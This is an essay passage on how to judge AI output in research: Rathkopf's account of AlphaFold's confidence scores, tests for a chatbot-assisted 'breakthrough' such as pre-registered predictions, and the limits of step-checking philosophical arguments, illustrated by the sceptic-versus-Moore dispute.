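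Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, argues that science can cope with such errors. He calls a hallucination *corrosive* if it would mislead researchers about something important and they cannot predict when such errors are likely. On this definition, researchers can make a hallucination harmless without preventing it if they know where to be careful.

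According to Rathkopf, AlphaFold's developers make this possible in two ways. They build knowledge of physics and chemistry into its training, for example by penalising predictions that put atoms impossibly close together. AlphaFold also gives each part of a prediction a confidence score, which it learned to estimate from structures that scientists had determined by experiment. Parts with no fixed shape usually get low scores and appear on screen as loose strands, so researchers can tell that they shouldn't rely on them.

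Rathkopf considers an objection based on earlier work by Eamon Duede, who sees systems like AlphaFold as tools for discovery. On that view, AlphaFold suggests hypotheses, and only later experiments justify believing them. Rathkopf replies that scientists already have some justification for believing a high-confidence prediction, because such predictions have usually agreed with later experiments.

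This reply is convincing for proteins like those in the experiments. It is weaker for unfamiliar molecules, because the scores have less of a track record on them. It is also hard to apply to a chatbot's theory of biology, because the claims in that theory don't each come with a similarly tested score. Rathkopf leaves open whether general-purpose models could become reliable in the same way, and he sets pure mathematics aside as a separate question.

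### Testing an apparent breakthrough

People without a research group or a tested workflow may have only a long conversation with a chatbot to rely on. *Your LLM-assisted scientific breakthrough probably isn't real*, a 2025 LessWrong post, warns that far more people have wrongly believed they made a discovery with an AI's help than have made one. It recommends several tests that don't depend on the chatbot's explanation being convincing.

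One option is to get a neutral review from a leading model that hasn't discussed the idea before. After a model has helped develop a theory for weeks, its conversation is full of reasons to support that theory. The user should decide in advance how to respond to a negative verdict, since it's tempting to explain one away after reading it. The reviewing model may still be too lenient or miss the error, so a good review is only a reason to continue working on the idea.

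A stronger test is for the user to write down what a specific, measurable hypothesis predicts, then run an experiment that could prove it wrong. Suppose someone tries 1,000 false formulas, each with a 1% chance of matching a known measurement. About ten will match by luck, and any of them could look impressive on its own. But each has only a 1% chance of matching a new, independent measurement, so there is about a 90% chance that all ten will fail.

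This evidence is harder to filter because the user couldn't have chosen the formula to fit the new measurement. The user can still filter by making many predictions and mentioning only the successful ones. Publishing all the predictions beforehand helps to prevent this.

Not all good science begins with a prediction and an experiment. Darwin's theory of evolution explained a wide range of existing observations, and much useful research consists of careful measurement. In such cases, reviewers can ask whether the theory explains facts that its author didn't know about or didn't use to develop it. They should also see the failed versions, because the final version may look sound by itself, as the reports from Miao's agents did.

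### Philosophical arguments

Many philosophical arguments are deductive, so step checking does apply to them, but it often leaves the main dispute untouched. Consider an old argument for scepticism:

1. If I know that I have hands, then I know that an evil demon isn't deceiving me about the whole world.
2. I don't know that an evil demon isn't deceiving me.
3. Therefore, I don't know that I have hands.

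The argument is valid. But an opponent following the English philosopher G. E. Moore can keep the first premise and argue that, since they know they have hands, they know that a demon isn't deceiving them. This argument is also valid, so a checker must pass both, even though each one's conclusion contradicts a premise of the other. To choose between them, a reader has to decide whether it's more certain that people know they have hands or that they can't rule out the demon. Some philosophers avoid the choice by rejecting the first premise.

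Doubts about several premises can also add up. In a valid argument, the chance that the conclusion is false is at most the sum of the chances that each premise is false. If two premises are each 95% likely, the conclusion is at least 90% likely. If ten premises are each 90% likely, their chances of being false add up to 100%, so the argument alone sets no minimum probability for the conclusion, which might still be true.

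An AI that can write a valid argument for a philosophical position can usually write one against it too, by choosing different plausible premises. If a user asks for arguments on only one side, the results are weak evidence that the side is right, because they leave out the arguments against it. It's better to ask for the strongest case on each side and find out which of its premises the other side rejects.

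Checking the steps can expose premises that the author left out. For example, someone might argue that brains produce consciousness, that computers don't have brains, and that computers therefore can't be conscious. This argument is invalid because something other than a brain might also produce consciousness. Adding the premise "only brains can produce consciousness" makes it valid, but anyone who doubted the conclusion is likely to doubt that premise for the same reason.
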